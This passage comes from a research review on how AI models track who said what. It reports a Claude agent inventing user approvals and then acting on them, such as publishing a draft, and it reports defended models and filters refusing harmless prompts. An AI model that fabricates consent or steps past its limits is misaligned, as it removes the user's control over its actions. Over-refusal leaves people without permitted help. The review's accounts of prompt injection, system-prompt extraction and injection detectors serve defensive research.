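Peng and Nuchged tested four models, three of which used about a third of the cue when intonation was the main sign that a sentence was a question. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, used none of it and answered "statement" every time, although its hidden states separated the questions from the statements perfectly. Across 11 combinations of model and recordings, Peng and Nuchged attribute seven failures mainly to underuse. However, Phi-4 lost much of the emotional information before it reached the language model, and Audio-Flamingo-3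 used 92% of the cue on one set of acted emotions.

They also showed that the internal signal can influence the answer. Pushing Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden state towards "angry" raised the share of angry recordings it recognised from 37% to 100%, but a strong enough push also made it label some other recordings as angry. Like Kwon's steering, which also suppressed feedback that people had requested, this shifts the model towards one answer without making it better at telling the cases apart.

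Attempts to strengthen the audio signal have had less success. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) reports that neither amplifying the audio pathway nor copying its later states back into earlier layers restored answers based on the voice. But the copying method also failed on the task other researchers designed it for, so, as with Mogford's steering experiment on role confusion, we can learn little from its failure here about how the models work.

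### When the voice should change the action

A caller's tone can change what a telephone agent ought to do. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) presents 183 scenarios built around this. In one, a customer of an energy company says, "Yes, I understand. Go ahead and schedule the disconnection for Friday, then." In one version of the call, a medical monitor is beeping in the background, and the industry's rules require the agent to put the disconnection on hold. The four best systems all identified the monitor when asked what they could hear, but three of them scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none applied the hold.

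Across 28 systems, agents carried out the routine request in 41% of the calls where the sound indicated a need for protection, and overreacted in 12% of ordinary calls. For a system that read only a transcript, the rates were 58% and 15%. For about 20 volunteers, the rates were 18% and 21% on the calls they answered. Being told that the voice mattered probably helped the volunteers, but they hadn't seen the rules that the systems were given in some scenarios.

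Mangla estimates that, for the four best systems, perfect hearing would improve performance on calls with a cue by only 4 percentage points, while perfect decisions would improve it by 28. Hearing was still the problem in some calls. For example, none of the four detected that a caller asking for an inhaler refill was gasping for breath, and all processed the refill.

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, by Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), found the same pattern in four commercial systems. All four acted on the words rather than the tone, although three could reliably identify the distress, fear or sarcasm. The test covered only three scenarios, with five runs of each condition.

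Some of these failures may occur because the model doesn't know how the cue should change its action. Mangla counts starting a hardship review as the correct action when a tearful customer offers to pay 40 dollars towards a debt, but taking the payment isn't obviously wrong unless the company has a rule about it. On emotional calls, the four best systems did 33 points better than the transcript-only comparison when their instructions stated the relevant rule, and no better when they didn't. Calls with and without a stated rule differ in other ways, so Mangla also added rules to calls that had lacked them. Adding both a rule and a written description of the caller's voice raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of correct actions on the emotional calls in this group from 40% to 83%.

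That description came from the instructions used to generate the voice, so a real system wouldn't have a description that good. Nearly all the calls also used the same synthetic voice. Still, the result resembles Kwon's finding that an explicit instruction closed most of the gap. In both cases the models did much better when the prompt connected what they had detected to what they should do.

The best systems were also much more likely to act on some feelings than on others. When they had identified panic, gasping or another sign of acute alarm, they followed the words instead of the feeling in only 6% of cases. When they had identified a quieter state, such as confusion or resignation, they did so in 52%. The volunteers showed a smaller difference in the same direction, so quiet distress may be easier for anyone to overlook.

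### A voice that doesn't fit the words

Listeners also use what a voice reveals about the speaker to predict what that person will say. *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (Wu, Duan and Cai, 2025) compared two audio models with the brain responses of 60 Mandarin speakers. Some of the test sentences broke a stereotype, as when a man says he is going for a manicure. Others were biologically impossible or close to it, as when a man talks about his first pregnancy.

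People's brains responded differently to the two kinds of mismatch. The manicure produced an N400, a response that starts around 300 milliseconds after a word and is usually larger when the word is hard to fit into its context. The pregnancy produced a P600, a later response that the researchers link to detecting and correcting an error. They think listeners adjust their picture of the man who gets manicures, but suspect they misheard the one who says he was pregnant.

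For the models, the researchers cut each recording off before the crucial word and calculated that word's surprisal:

$$S(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{instructions and recording so far})$$

The less probability a model assigns to a word, the higher the word's surprisal. With Qwen2-Audio, a mismatched voice raised surprisal by 0.41 bits in Chinese and 0.73 bits in English, meaning the word was typically about 25% less likely in Chinese and 40% less likely in English. With Ultravox 0.5, the voice made no detectable difference. Neither model responded differently to broken stereotypes than to biological impossibilities.

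Qwen2-Audio's surprisal also predicted the size of people's N400 responses, but this is weaker evidence of a human-like process than it seems. The relationship was about as strong when the voice fitted the words as when it didn't. The analysis of brain responses also doesn't appear to have controlled for how predictable each word was from the text alone, so the relationship may only mean that people and models both find unusual words harder to predict, whoever is speaking. Both models are also small and fairly old.

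Even so, the effect of the mismatched voice on Qwen2-Audio is surprising. The model used a speaker's voice to predict what a man or a child was likely to say next, but in Koduru and colleagues' experiment its descriptions of tone depended almost entirely on the words.

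## Errors about who said what

A model can be wrong about who said something, which is a more basic error than missing a speaker's distress. Developers who use Claude have seen it write an instruction and then attribute it to them.

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases. Claude Code is an Anthropic program that lets Claude write software and run commands on a developer's computer. In the first case, Dwyer had asked Claude to preview a draft article and list the five worst errors. Claude listed five typos, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the second case, Claude had failed to find some cheap flights and asked whether to search again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, giving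 thanks for the effort so far and promising to check the missing routes by hand.

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on LessWrong, reports the same kind of error when Claude Code was working alone, checking on training runs at intervals. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message to itself that began with "Human:" and then obeyed it, for example by changing how it monitored the runs. This happened with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

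One commenter on the post had a similar experience. Claude had asked whether to commit some changes (save them to the project's history) and update a file of standing instructions. After a notice that a background task had finished, a message appeared that began "Yes, please commit" and said what the file should contain. The commenter interrupted to say they hadn't typed it. Claude agreed that the message wasn't theirs, whereas Dwyer's Claude had insisted on the opposite. Neither answer is good evidence of where the message came from, since Claude may have taken the commenter's word for it.

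### Faulty software or a confused model

In a later post, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) blamed the software around the model for labelling Claude's internal messages as the user's. If that is right, Claude read its input correctly, and when it said "that was your message", it was accurately reporting a false label.

Claude Code has had faults of this kind. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed one that treated automatic messages from scheduled tasks and other services as keyboard input, so those messages could approve an action. Context Studios' *Claude Code 2.1.166* describes another change from the same month, which stopped messages passed on from other Claude sessions from carrying the user's authority. Dwyer first suspected something close to this, that the trouble came from subagents, the helpers to which Claude hands parts of a job.

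But a false label can't be the full explanation. The line about the typos was a reply to the list Claude had just made, so a model must have written it, whatever label it then received. Anthropic traced some complaints about forgetfulness to a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, but that bug appeared too late to be the cause. According to Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it began with a change on 26 March, two months after Dwyer's first report.

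Similar reports from other programs also suggest that the fault is not in Claude Code alone. Dwyer's readers mentioned several such programs, including the ChatGPT website. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user running Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor, another coding program, describes messages they never sent, such as one in Chinese choosing option B. The model is the more obvious common factor, though Cursor and Claude Code could have similar bugs.

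Some readers noticed that the errors tended to occur when a conversation neared the maximum length the model could take. Long inputs may well make it harder to keep track of speakers, but a long session also gives every kind of error more chances to happen. Separating these explanations would require comparing the number of errors per message in short and long sessions.

If the model itself is responsible, the first of its two mistakes is writing a line in the user's voice. Any language model can do this because it learned from text that contains every side of a dialogue. In another case that Dwyer cites, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval. The most likely reply to such a question is yes, and a model that doesn't stop after asking may write that reply itself.

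The model then attributes the line to the user. The software may still tag it "assistant", but the wording suggests a user, and such wording outweighed the tag in Ye and colleagues' probe experiments. A line that begins with "Human:" also contains an imitation marker, the cue that led some models to misidentify the speaker in the "who said what" test.

The first mistake seems more likely when something else appears where the model would normally get a reply, as the notice about the background task did in the commenter's case. yurukusa (2026), an independent website, describes a related failure in Opus 4.8. When one of several simultaneous commands fails, Claude Code may cancel the others and return empty results. In one reported case, the model invented both the missing output and an instruction from the user.

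The closest thing to a statement from Anthropic is a line in its July 2026 release notes. Notices about background tasks now explicitly state that no human has provided any input, which Anthropic says prevents Claude Code from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The word "fabricated" suggests that the model was writing the approvals. The fix suggests this too, because adding a sentence for the model to read would be an odd way to correct a wrong label.

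These cases probably have more than one cause. Style best explains why Claude believed the replies it had invented, and lost labels explain why automatic messages passed for messages typed by the user. A screenshot usually isn't enough to identify the cause of a particular case, because it doesn't show which tags the model received.

### What a false approval can do

Misattributing a sentence is mostly a nuisance in an ordinary chat, but it matters more in a program that can act, because the user's words serve as permission. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, approves many steps without asking. According to Anthropic, it blocks commands that would discard unsaved work unless the user asked for that, and commands that would destroy cloud infrastructure unless the user named the specific set of resources.

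A check that looks for a request from the user could accept one that the model invented. Dwyer passes on a case from Reddit in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a machine with an expensive AI chip, and then claimed that the user had said it. A check that uses the software's own record of what the user typed should catch this error, but one that relies on the model's account of the conversation may not.

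Many people told Dwyer to give Claude less access. Dwyer thought this missed the point, because users decide how much to trust a model by learning what kinds of mistakes it makes. Less access would still limit the damage. A common compromise is to let the model prepare a risky step and ask before taking it, but this offers no protection if the model answers its own question.

A commenter on the LessWrong post raised the more worrying possibility that a model may invent a user's approval when obeying the user conflicts with finishing a task the easy way. For example, it might invent a user who says it can skip a test that its code fails. Dwyer's two cases fit this idea, since the invented replies let Claude leave the typos alone and stop looking for flights. The "Yes, please commit" message fits less well, because it gave Claude more to do. All three are also things that users often say, so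 the cases don't show that Claude had a motive.

A false line also stays in the conversation, which the model rereads at every turn. Bensen (2026) argues in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* that this makes such errors hard to repair. People normally correct a misunderstanding as soon as it shows up in the other person's reply. But here the model presents the false statement as already agreed, so the user has to reopen a question that appears settled.

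In one of Bensen's examples, Bensen and a model had developed a document together. Bensen asked whether "we" were sneaking another section into the methodology, and the model answered that "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section". If this is an error, the most likely cause is a memory failure, because the decisions about the document were spread over a long session. But "you" is also a natural way to address someone about their own document, and Bensen chose and judged the example alone.

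Another model may not notice when a record is wrong. In Bensen's other example, a frustrated programmer says that they will unify their code in the future but need to escape a loop today. The model writes "no 'later we'll unify'" in its plan, which turns a postponed commitment into something to avoid. Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, and none identified the reversal without help. However, the phrase could mean only that the code won't be unified today, in which case the models had less of an error to find.

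### Testing models' memory for their own words

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) measured how often a model mistakes its own words for someone else's. They gave six open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families a task that psychologists use to study source monitoring in people. In half of the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second one. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to think of a second. In both cases, the model then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had thought of it itself.

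When the question came immediately, every model recognised all of its own words, but a model that always answered "mine" would also score 100% on those words. The smallest Gemma model correctly identified only 48% of the supplied words in one version of the test, so it may have been biased towards answering "mine". Llama 3.3 identified 94% to 100% of the supplied words, so it could distinguish them from its own.

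Some errors occurred before the models were asked about the source. In the other version, the smallest Gemma model miscopied 63% of the supplied words. If a model has replaced the user's word with its own, it isn't obvious what the right answer about the source is.

In a second experiment, models went through 10 or 20 pairs before the researchers asked about any of them. In some conversations, they also received feedback on each answer. These are the average shares of correct answers:

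| Condition | Model's own words | Supplied words | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, no feedback | 38% | 76% | 57% |
| Delay with feedback | 57% | 57% | 57% |

The delay reversed the pattern, so that models now did much better on supplied words. But a model can get this pattern without recognising anything, by answering "outside" most of the time. To separate recognition from such a preference, Ranjan and colleagues calculated

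$$d' = z(\text{own words called own}) - z(\text{supplied words called own})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. If a model labels 40% of its own words as its own, and also 40% of the supplied words, $d'$ is 0 and the model can't tell them apart. A $d'$ of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct answers from a model with no preference for either answer.

Without feedback, most models scored close to 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, scoring about 2.0 in the shorter conversations and 1.6 in the longer ones. The gap between 38% and 76% therefore reflects a tendency to answer "outside" more than a better memory for supplied words. One version of the larger Gemma model answered "outside" for all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations.

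Ranjan and colleagues note that the models' better scores on supplied words fit the theory of human source monitoring, in which outside events leave richer memory traces than one's own ideas. People doing similar tasks also tend to mistake imagined words for words they saw, though their accuracy is well above chance. For most of these models, a preference for one answer explains the result just as well.

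Feedback removed the preference on average without raising overall accuracy. The smallest Gemma model's $d'$ fell to about −0.95 in the shorter conversations, so it tended to give the wrong answer for both kinds of word. A model can't do that consistently without some information about the source, so it seems to have swapped the two answers. Llama 3.3 became slightly more accurate in the shorter conversations, but it was now usually more confident when wrong than when right.

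This task tests memory of where a word came from much more than it tests style, because a single word has hardly any style. The model wrote the second word in both conditions, whether it was copying or inventing, so the role tag on its message didn't reveal the source. The model had to check whether the user's earlier message already contained the word. "Memory" is slightly misleading here, since the earlier messages should still have been in the input. The researchers left the maximum input length at their software's default, so the software may have cut off the start of some conversations, but Llama 3.3's good scores suggest that this wasn't the main problem.

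The models in this experiment made the same kind of error as Claude, crediting their own words to someone else. However, they had no trouble recognising their own words immediately after producing them, whereas Claude published the draft immediately after inventing the order to do so. Poor memory for sources therefore explains Claude's later denial better than it explains the original mistake.

### Matching lines to speakers

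Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2024), in *Speaker Verification in Agent-generated Conversations*, compared how well people and a model recognise speakers without labels. Ten people and ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, judged whether two sets of lines came from the same speaker. The lines came from films, sitcoms, counselling sessions and chats about people's interests.

Given only the lines, people were right 56.5% of the time and ChatGPT 55% to 57%, depending on the prompt. Guessing would score 50%, so evidently neither could get much from style. With whole conversations, people's accuracy rose to 67% and ChatGPT's to as much as 74%, perhaps because other characters sometimes mentioned the speaker's name, which would make it hardly necessary to judge style.

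The results were very different when the two speakers came from the same conversation, with people scoring 73% and ChatGPT 41% to 49%. People had noticed that some pairs of lines belonged to one conversation and concluded that they must come from different speakers, so their higher score doesn't show that they are better at recognising how someone talks. ChatGPT may have taken the shared topic as a sign of a shared speaker, which is the best explanation for its errors here. Small models that Yang and colleagues trained for the task did better overall, but they were also less accurate when the speakers came from the same conversation.

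Even when a transcript names its speakers, a model may not use the names. Snepvangers's bachelor's thesis, *LLM performance on multi-interlocutor NLI tasks* (2026), asked five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to judge whether a statement followed from a transcript, contradicted it or did neither. The statements took the point of view of the last speaker to appear. A model that kept track of each speaker's views should therefore do better once that speaker had said something, and probably worse as the number of speakers grew.

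Accuracy stayed around 60% with anything from two to seven speakers, in transcripts of similar length. An earlier classifier that saw only the statements, without the conversations, had scored 58.9%, so the models may have relied on hints in the statements. For example, people who write a contradictory statement tend to use words like "not". The labels were available throughout, and transcripts of about 300 characters hardly tested memory, so the most likely explanation is the wording of the statements rather than the speakers' style. If the models barely used the conversations, we can also learn little from these results about how well they could track speakers if they had to.

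### Which voice spoke

Listeners to a recording identify speakers by voice instead of by name. *Just ASR + LLM?* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses dialogues from the English listening test in China's college entrance exam. In one, a man says he loves fish and a woman says she would rather have beef. To answer a question about what the woman likes to eat, a listener has to know which voice is hers. Other questions also mention the woman or the man, but a listener can answer them from the words alone.

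The researchers sorted 919 questions into these two kinds and compared two audio models with Llama 3, which read a transcript:

| System | Words are enough | Must know which voice spoke |
|---|---|---|
| WavLLM, from the recording | 73.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-Audio, from the recording | 62.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3, no speaker labels | 86.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3, turns separated by speaker | 86.3% | 66.4% |
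| Llama 3, turns and gender labelled | 88.7% | 91.8% |

Missing speaker labels best explain these errors. Llama 3 understood the conversations well enough to answer, but needed to know which speaker was the woman. Separating the turns hardly helped, because it showed that there were two speakers but not which was which. The last figure is probably a little high, because the researchers had used GPT-4 with labelled transcripts to decide which questions depended on the speaker. This group therefore consists of questions that a text model can answer with the labels.

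A simpler test confirmed that the audio models made little use of the voices. The researchers generated 1,000 short dialogues in which a man and a woman each named a favourite food, drink or city. When both favourites were among the answers, the models did no better than a random choice between the two. When the right answer was "none of the above" but the other speaker's favourite was among the options, WavLLM almost always chose that favourite, so it had picked up the favourite without linking it to the right speaker. These are old models, and the audio models of 2026 may well do better.

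### Recognising other models

Models have writing habits too, and other models might use them to tell who they are talking to. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) showed models from five families one another's answers and asked them which family had written each. The answers included maths solutions, code, summaries, conversations, and opinions on politics and moral questions.

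The models did best on their own family, and many recognised its answers more than 90% of the time. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of reliable recognition. But a model that gives its own family's name for nearly everything would also score above 90% on its own family. The main results therefore use a measure that penalises such false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For GPT models, $R$ is the share of GPT answers that the model identifies as GPT, and $P$ is the share of its "GPT" verdicts that are correct. On the maths solutions, GPT models scored 0.37 at recognising their own family. If the five families were equally common, a model that always answered "GPT" would have an $R$ of 1, a $P$ of 0.2 and a score of 0.33. Much of the apparent self-recognition could then come from a tendency to answer "GPT".

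There is better evidence that models recognise styles they saw in training. The judge named the right family 33.8% of the time when the other model was released before the judge's training data ended, and 14.9% of the time when it was released later. Judges from other families recognised GPT models most easily, and Choi and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT's output is so common in other models' training data. The newer models may also have been harder to identify for other reasons.

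Style was only part of what made the model families recognisable. It was the main clue to Llama, while style and reasoning both mattered for GPT. Claude stood out more for its opinions than for its style. When a judge has no knowledge of a model's style, that gap explains its mistakes better than over-reliance on style does.

### Replying as someone in the user's story

A model can also get its own role wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop flattering people who ask for personal advice (*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*). Sometimes a trained model answered as another person in the user's story instead of as an assistant, and described its own hurt feelings.

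The training method makes this error easy to understand. For each request, the model listed other people whom the user's actions might affect and wrote several possible replies. Because models tend to side with the user, the researchers had it write some replies from those people's points of view. One user wanted an AI to write their reviews of conference papers, and one of these replies was, "Don't you owe it to your fellow researchers to read their work?" The model then judged whether each person would find each reply acceptable, and training favoured replies that nobody rejected.

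This worked well against flattery. Across four models, the average rate at which they endorsed users' plans to cause harm fell by 89%. But some of the favoured replies presumably sounded like a hurt friend or colleague, and training would then have rewarded that voice along with the criticism. Style is therefore the best explanation here, though it came from the training examples and not from the user's message. The models may have correctly identified who had written to them.

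One more round of training solved the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had an untrained copy of the model sort new replies into those from an assistant and those from a character, then trained the model to prefer the assistant's replies. The copy could evidently distinguish the two voices well enough for this to work, though the original training had never required that distinction.

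## Ways to make models track the true speaker and the goal

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stopped their model from answering as a character by training it further, but this worked only because they had noticed the error and could collect examples of it. The software around a model already has a record of each message's role, but marks it only once, in a tag at the start of the message. Several research groups have tried marking every token with its role, so that the model has less to infer.

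### A label on every token

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) describes the simplest version. The software passes on each token's role along with the token, and the model adds a list of numbers for the role to the usual one for the token:

$$x_t = E(w_t) + s_{r_t}$$

Here $E(w_t)$ is the usual list of numbers for token $w_t$, and $s_{r_t}$ is a learned list for its role, which is one of four. The word "barbecue" would enter the network as different numbers depending on whether a user typed it or a web page contained it. An imitation marker couldn't change the role label, because the software assigns it.

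But a model can ignore a label. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored well if it carried out the instruction only when it appeared in the instruction part. Models with added role vectors did not consistently score better than ordinary models given markers around each part and a prompt explaining them.

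Zverev and colleagues got better results by rotating the numbers for data tokens. They turned each pair of numbers $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$, a quarter turn that needs no extra parameters. After ordinary instruction training with no attacks in it, these models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than the ordinary ones. On one set of planted instructions, the average success rate fell from 46% to 28%. The models stayed about as useful, although Mistral 7B did worse on one of the measures. Rotation may have worked better because it moves every token in a different direction, while an added vector separates data from instructions along a single direction, which later layers can disregard with little loss.

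Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a label added only at the input loses its effect deeper in the network, so they added a learned role vector at every layer. This adds about 400,000 parameters to a model with eight billion, or 0.005%. Attacks that used the model's gradients to find effective wording succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often than against earlier designs, with little loss of usefulness. All the versions had also been trained against attacks, so these gains came on top of that training. The scheme gives system and user instructions the same label, so it can help a model separate instructions from data but can't help it rank the system message above the user.

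Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also limit how much the model can draw on outside text. They label each token as coming from the operator, the model itself, the user or an outside source. In each layer, the model computes a score $a_{ij}$ that determines how much attention token $i$ pays to token $j$, and they add a learned bias $b$ that depends on the two labels:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b(r_i, r_j)$$

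Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states and $d$ is their length. A bias of −3, for example, cuts a token's weight to about a twentieth of its value before the model rescales the weights to sum to 1. Training makes the bias strongly negative when the model's own tokens attend to outside text and leaves it near zero when they attend to the user's text. Zhang and colleagues report that attacks almost never succeeded on four test sets, that the model resisted attacks designed with full access to it, and that it followed instructions about as well as the original model.

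However, the bias applies to a whole web page. It reduces attention to the opening hours a user asked about as much as to a planted command, so the model still has to learn from examples which parts to use. Any drop in accuracy would probably appear first in answers to questions that only the page can answer.

### Gaps and separate streams

Wang and colleagues tried the simpler change of leaving a gap between the position numbers of the system and user tokens. Tokens are normally numbered consecutively, so if the last system token is number $k$, the first user token is $k+1$. They numbered the first user token $k+1+d$ instead, with $d$ set to 512 for Llama-3-8B and 256 for Gemma-2-9B, and then fine-tuned the models on prompts numbered this way.

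With the same training examples, adding the gap raised the share of failed attempts to extract Llama's system message from 33% to 62%. It helped less against attempts to force a particular answer, where the share that failed rose from 33% to 37%, and in one other set of attacks that share fell from 90% to 85%. Retraining the markers between messages, without a gap, barely helped. On ordinary password checks, the models with a gap were 96% or 97% accurate, compared with 98% without one. A gap marks a boundary but doesn't show which role is on either side. That is enough when a prompt has one system message followed by one user message, but an agent's conversation switches between several roles many times.

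A more radical design replaces the single stream of tokens with a separate stream for each role. In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) arrange these streams like the columns of a table, and the model processes one row at a time. The model can read earlier rows in every column, so it has access to what the user has typed so far. In one example, a user is still typing about mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner when the model, writing in its own column, tells them to stop.

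To test whether this also helps against attacks, Su and colleagues trained two small models, each once on separate streams and once on the same data merged into one stream. The training data contained no examples of attacks. On one set of planted instructions, separate streams reduced the attack success rate from 76% to 42% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 42% for Qwen3-4B. On another set, in which attackers try to extract a secret, at least 95% of attempts succeeded against every version. With separate streams, Qwen2.5-7B followed instructions about as well, and Qwen3-4B followed them better.

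Su and colleagues credit the architecture, but they changed several parts of it at once. Each stream has its own position numbers and its own learned vector, much like the role vectors above, so the comparison doesn't show how much separating the streams contributed. The main drawback is that this design needs new training data. People rarely record conversations in parallel columns, so Su and colleagues had other models generate them.

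Edelman and colleagues point out that the tests of added role vectors, position gaps and separate streams did not include imitation markers. Software-assigned labels ought to help with these, but a model that learned to rely on imitation markers in pretraining might continue to do so.

### Checking the model's reading against the record

Another approach is to monitor an unmodified model for role confusion while it runs. The software running the model has a record of which passages came from tools, so it can raise an alarm if the model's hidden states indicate that the model is treating one of them as a user's message.

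Edelman and colleagues first tried quoting a passage to the model and asking, as the user, "Did I send this to you?" The answers from Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B revealed every case in which an injected passage had fooled the model, with no false alarms. But the extra question takes computing time, and an injected passage can influence the answer. In tests with passages that did so, the method caught none of them on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

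Edelman and colleagues then trained a linear probe to estimate, for each token, whether the model treats it as tool output. The probe has to make the same mistakes as the model to be useful, because a probe that always recovered the true role would always agree with the software and never raise an alarm. Training it on attacks labeled with the true roles could teach it to do exactly that, so they used conversations without attacks, where the model's reading and the true role should match.

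They filled these conversations with random tokens. A probe trained on real conversations could learn that curly brackets usually mean a tool and polite questions usually mean a user, whatever role the model itself assigns. Random tokens contain no such hints, so the probe has to rely on signs of the model's own tracking of the conversation. This is probably why random tokens worked best, though Edelman and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it. The probe also reacted to injected text that sounded like a user, even though its training data contained no meaningful text. That fits Ye and colleagues' view that tags and style affect the same internal feature.

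Probes modelled on Ye and colleagues' method did worse than the new probes, even after Edelman and colleagues picked the best of more than 100 versions for each model. Random tokens may not be the only reason, because the new probes also learned from 86,650 whole conversations instead of 250 single-message passages.

#### What the detection curves show

The probe scores each tool message by its most suspicious token, and the software flags the message if the score passes a threshold. A detection curve shows, for every threshold, what share of attacks the detector catches and what share of clean messages it flags by mistake. Edelman and colleagues focus on the part of the curve where the detector flags less than 1% of clean messages. If one tool message in 10,000 contained an attack, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms for every attack.

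On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged no clean messages. With only about 2,150 clean runs and conversations, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700. The clean examples were also ordinary agent work. A harmless web page that reproduces a chat might well be flagged, because Ye and colleagues' probes classified whole chats inside tool tags as user text.

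The 99% figure covers only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. This restriction makes sense for a detector of role confusion, since an attack that never fools the model may cause no confusion to detect. But the probe can't catch an attack in which the model correctly identifies a passage as part of a web page and obeys it anyway. The method adds very little computation, but it needs access to hidden states, so only someone running the model can use it. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

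### Detecting an attack or detecting its success

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, question what detectors based on hidden states and attention measure. They adapted five of them to the same prompts and tested them on 2,000 attacks per model. They then looked separately at attacks that the model obeyed and attacks that it didn't. These are the results for three of the detectors, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B:

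| Detector | What it looks for | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Signs that the prompt contains an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Adapted role probe | Outside text that resembles system text | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

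Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. PIShield was best at detecting attacks that would have failed anyway, probably because an obvious injection is easy for both the detector and the model to recognise. Attention Tracker was much better at detecting the attacks that worked.

The way Gupta and Tembey chose the attacks may explain part of this pattern. They replaced some failed attacks with reworded versions that succeeded, and these made up 41% of the successes on Gemma. A detector that happened to respond to the new wording would therefore seem good at detecting success. However, the pattern was the same on Qwen, where the reworded attacks made up only 7% of the successes.

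The role probe's modest scores don't contradict Edelman and colleagues' result. Gupta and Tembey used a version of the original probe, measured how much the text resembled a system message instead of a user's, and included many attacks that didn't imitate anyone. In gpt-oss-20b, the system score also depended mostly on position. Gupta and Tembey's results support Edelman and colleagues' decision to count only attacks that had fooled the model.

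Correctly detecting an injection inside the model may make no difference unless something acts on the detection. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment with Qwen3-8B in which a probe flagged 634 steps that contained an injection. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly mentioned the risk but still failed to protect the user.

### When a defence learns the wrong lesson

Many developers instead train models to resist attacks, and robustness to one kind of cue often fails to transfer to another. Such training can also make a model reject harmless text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested two well-known training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, by putting two harmless exam questions into one prompt. The table shows how often the models refused each question:

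| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 0.5% | 4% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6% | 90% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 90% |

Llama-3's accuracy on the second question fell from 62% to 5% with StruQ. In this kind of training, the example attacks are often unrelated tasks added after the real one, and a chemistry question that follows a law question resembles such an attack. Only the role indicated that both questions came from the user, but the training had evidently taught the model to rely on position.

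Li and colleagues also tested 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "override". LakeraGuard, a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model, rejected 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Another filter, ProtectAIv2, rejected 53.9% of them and 13.8% of the ordinary ones. Li and colleagues attribute the higher rates to these words, but removing them only reduced LakeraGuard's rate to 47.7%, so something else about the prompts must account for most of the difference. The words explain much more of the difference for ProtectAIv2, whose rate fell to 23.8%. The models with StruQ or SecAlign rejected at most 16% of the 113 prompts.

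### What a correct label leaves open

Even if one of these remedies worked perfectly and a model always knew who had written what, it could still delete all the files of a user who had asked it to "clean up my desktop". Knowing who wrote the request isn't enough to determine whether the user wanted the files sorted or deleted.

A strict label can even stop a model from doing what the user wants. If a user writes "follow the setup steps in this file", the steps are labeled as data, but the user wants the model to carry them out. Zverev and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their method to software with fixed roles, such as an email program that should never follow instructions in an email. In a general assistant, whether a sentence in a file counts as an instruction depends on what the user is trying to do.

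#### Stating the goal

The easiest method is to state the goal in the prompt, which requires no retraining. This worked nearly as well as steering for Kwon's small model. In some of Mangla's phone calls, adding a rule and a description of the caller's voice roughly doubled Gemini 3.7 Flash's correct actions. The statement has to be specific, because Kwon's vaguer instruction made the replies worse, and general prompts about a speaker's motives had mixed results in comprehension tests.

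Someone also has to foresee what could go wrong. A user who realised that "clean up" might mean "delete" would probably have phrased the request differently. A company can write rules for situations it expects, such as a caller in distress, but not for every ambiguous request.

To use a stated goal, a model must also correctly identify who wrote it. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with a fixed command, text on a web page could affect whether a model complied by suggesting that the command came from the user. A model should therefore rely on a sentence about what the user wants only if the user or the operator wrote it.

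#### Asking a clarifying question

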